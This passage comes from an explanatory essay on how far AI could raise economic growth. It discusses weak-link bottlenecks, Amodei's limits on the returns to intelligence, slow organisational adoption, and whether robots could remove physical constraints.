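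Jones is more cautious about a single burst of automation in a later calculation. AI that replaced half of all economic inputs would raise output by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the calculation. The weak-link formula gives that result for an elasticity of 0.2. For the next decade, Jones and Tonetti cite older estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth (Daron Acemoglu) or 0.7 points a year (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel).

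Economists' beliefs about the pace of AI explain less of this spread than one might expect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. This fits with the elasticity being the main unknown. In Epoch AI's formula, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 10 changes the result sixteenfold, while raising the share of remote work from 34 to 46 percent with the elasticity at 0.5 moves the ceiling only from 1.5 to 1.9.

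### Whether intelligence can get round physical limits

The models above hold the physical tasks fixed and estimate the gains from cheaper desk work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that the physical tasks will stay as they are. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He doesn't expect it to transform the world in days. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given problem. Just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, a laboratory gains little from more thinking during the week its cells take to grow.

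Amodei lists five things that hold intelligence back:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and hardware
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than measurements to choose between them
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and the need for people's consent
- the laws of physics

He thinks most of these limits are firm in the short run but looser in the long run, because intelligence makes it possible to work around them. Researchers might use cells in a dish to learn what now requires live animals, build an instrument that supplies the missing data, or make clinical trials cheaper. For the single project, he expects AI to shrink the physical part as well as the desk part.

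Amodei's best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that biologists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. They had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Amodei estimates that biologists make roughly one discovery of this importance each year, that these discoveries account for more than half of progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. If the delay was mostly a wait for somebody to have the idea, p for such discoveries is close to 1 and the limit on the speed-up is very high.

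Some of those 25 years were spent on experiments to find out how the bacterial system works, so the delay wasn't all thinking time. Discoveries also look more obvious in hindsight, and there is no list of the ideas that seemed equally promising but failed in the lab. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, though he is more explicit than most about what AI can't speed up.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that without major investment in laboratories, cheaper ideas will only lengthen the queue for laboratory experiments. They don't think more money can easily fix every shortage. Large physics facilities take years to build, for example, and the supply of some rare materials depends on a few countries. A laboratory could spend its savings from desk work on more instruments and technicians, but it would have to compete for them with other laboratories doing the same.

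### Slow adoption of the computer part

In the next few years, the gains may be limited by how long organisations take to use what AI can already do, rather than by physical work. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes several delays between a new AI ability and its economic effect: companies have to build products around it, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank follow one case through four stages: language models, AI code editors, individuals writing simple apps with those editors, and highly personalised software. In his account, tests of a model don't show whether the products built on it are useful.

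In the formula, slow adoption means that R rises gradually. How much output this forgoes again depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, with nobody changing jobs, tripling effective remote labour raises output by 29 percent, more than half of what unlimited remote labour could add. An economy with strong physical bottlenecks would therefore get most of its gain from modest adoption, and further gains would come more slowly. With a high elasticity, slow adoption forgoes far more output, because most of the gain comes from later increases in R.

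History offers some support for Kapoor and Narayanan. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that growth in American income per person has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes both. But AI agents, unlike earlier inventions, can help install themselves. They already write the software that connects them to a company's systems, and Project Fetch suggested that they can do much of this work for robots too. They can't give a regulator's approval or make a hospital's staff trust them, so the remaining delays would come mostly from people.

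Someone who wants to do harm faces fewer of these delays. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so they want governments to invest in society's ability to withstand attacks. Jones argues that because an economy depends on every one of its weak links, damaging a single link can be very costly.

### If robots remove the weak links

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. He doesn't dispute that weak links limit output, but he argues that the elasticity stops mattering once no weak link needs human labour. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. After that, he thinks, other limits such as energy supply would take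 over.

He bases the date partly on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can finish, which he thinks will carry over to physical tasks. The evidence in the previous section gives limited support for that, because robots have beaten some forecasts in demonstrations but are seldom cheaper than people. The record on computer tasks is weak evidence about physical ones, because an AI can practise a computer task millions of times at almost no cost, while a robot arm has to move on each attempt.

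In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth also explodes when machines can do every task. They disagree with the blogger about when that will happen and whether people will keep a small share of the tasks. In the growth model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep some physical work when computing power is limited, simply because automating it takes a lot of that power. When computing power is unlimited, they are sure to keep some if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. It is hard to name a task in a laboratory or clinic or on a building site that clearly meets that condition, apart from those where people insist on a human being. The physical limit on expert work is therefore more likely to be long-lasting than permanent.

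Some economists think growth could explode even before the last bottleneck is removed. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), this can happen in a model by Tom Davidson and co-authors if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, because faster research in some industries feeds into others. The model doesn't predict whether real automation will spread that fast, which depends on robots and adoption.

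Output also doesn't measure everything people would gain. The Conversable Economist post raises the possibility that AI-based research could give the average person several more decades of healthy life, and suggests this might matter more than faster growth. Much of that benefit would not show up in output, and it would still have to wait for trials in people.
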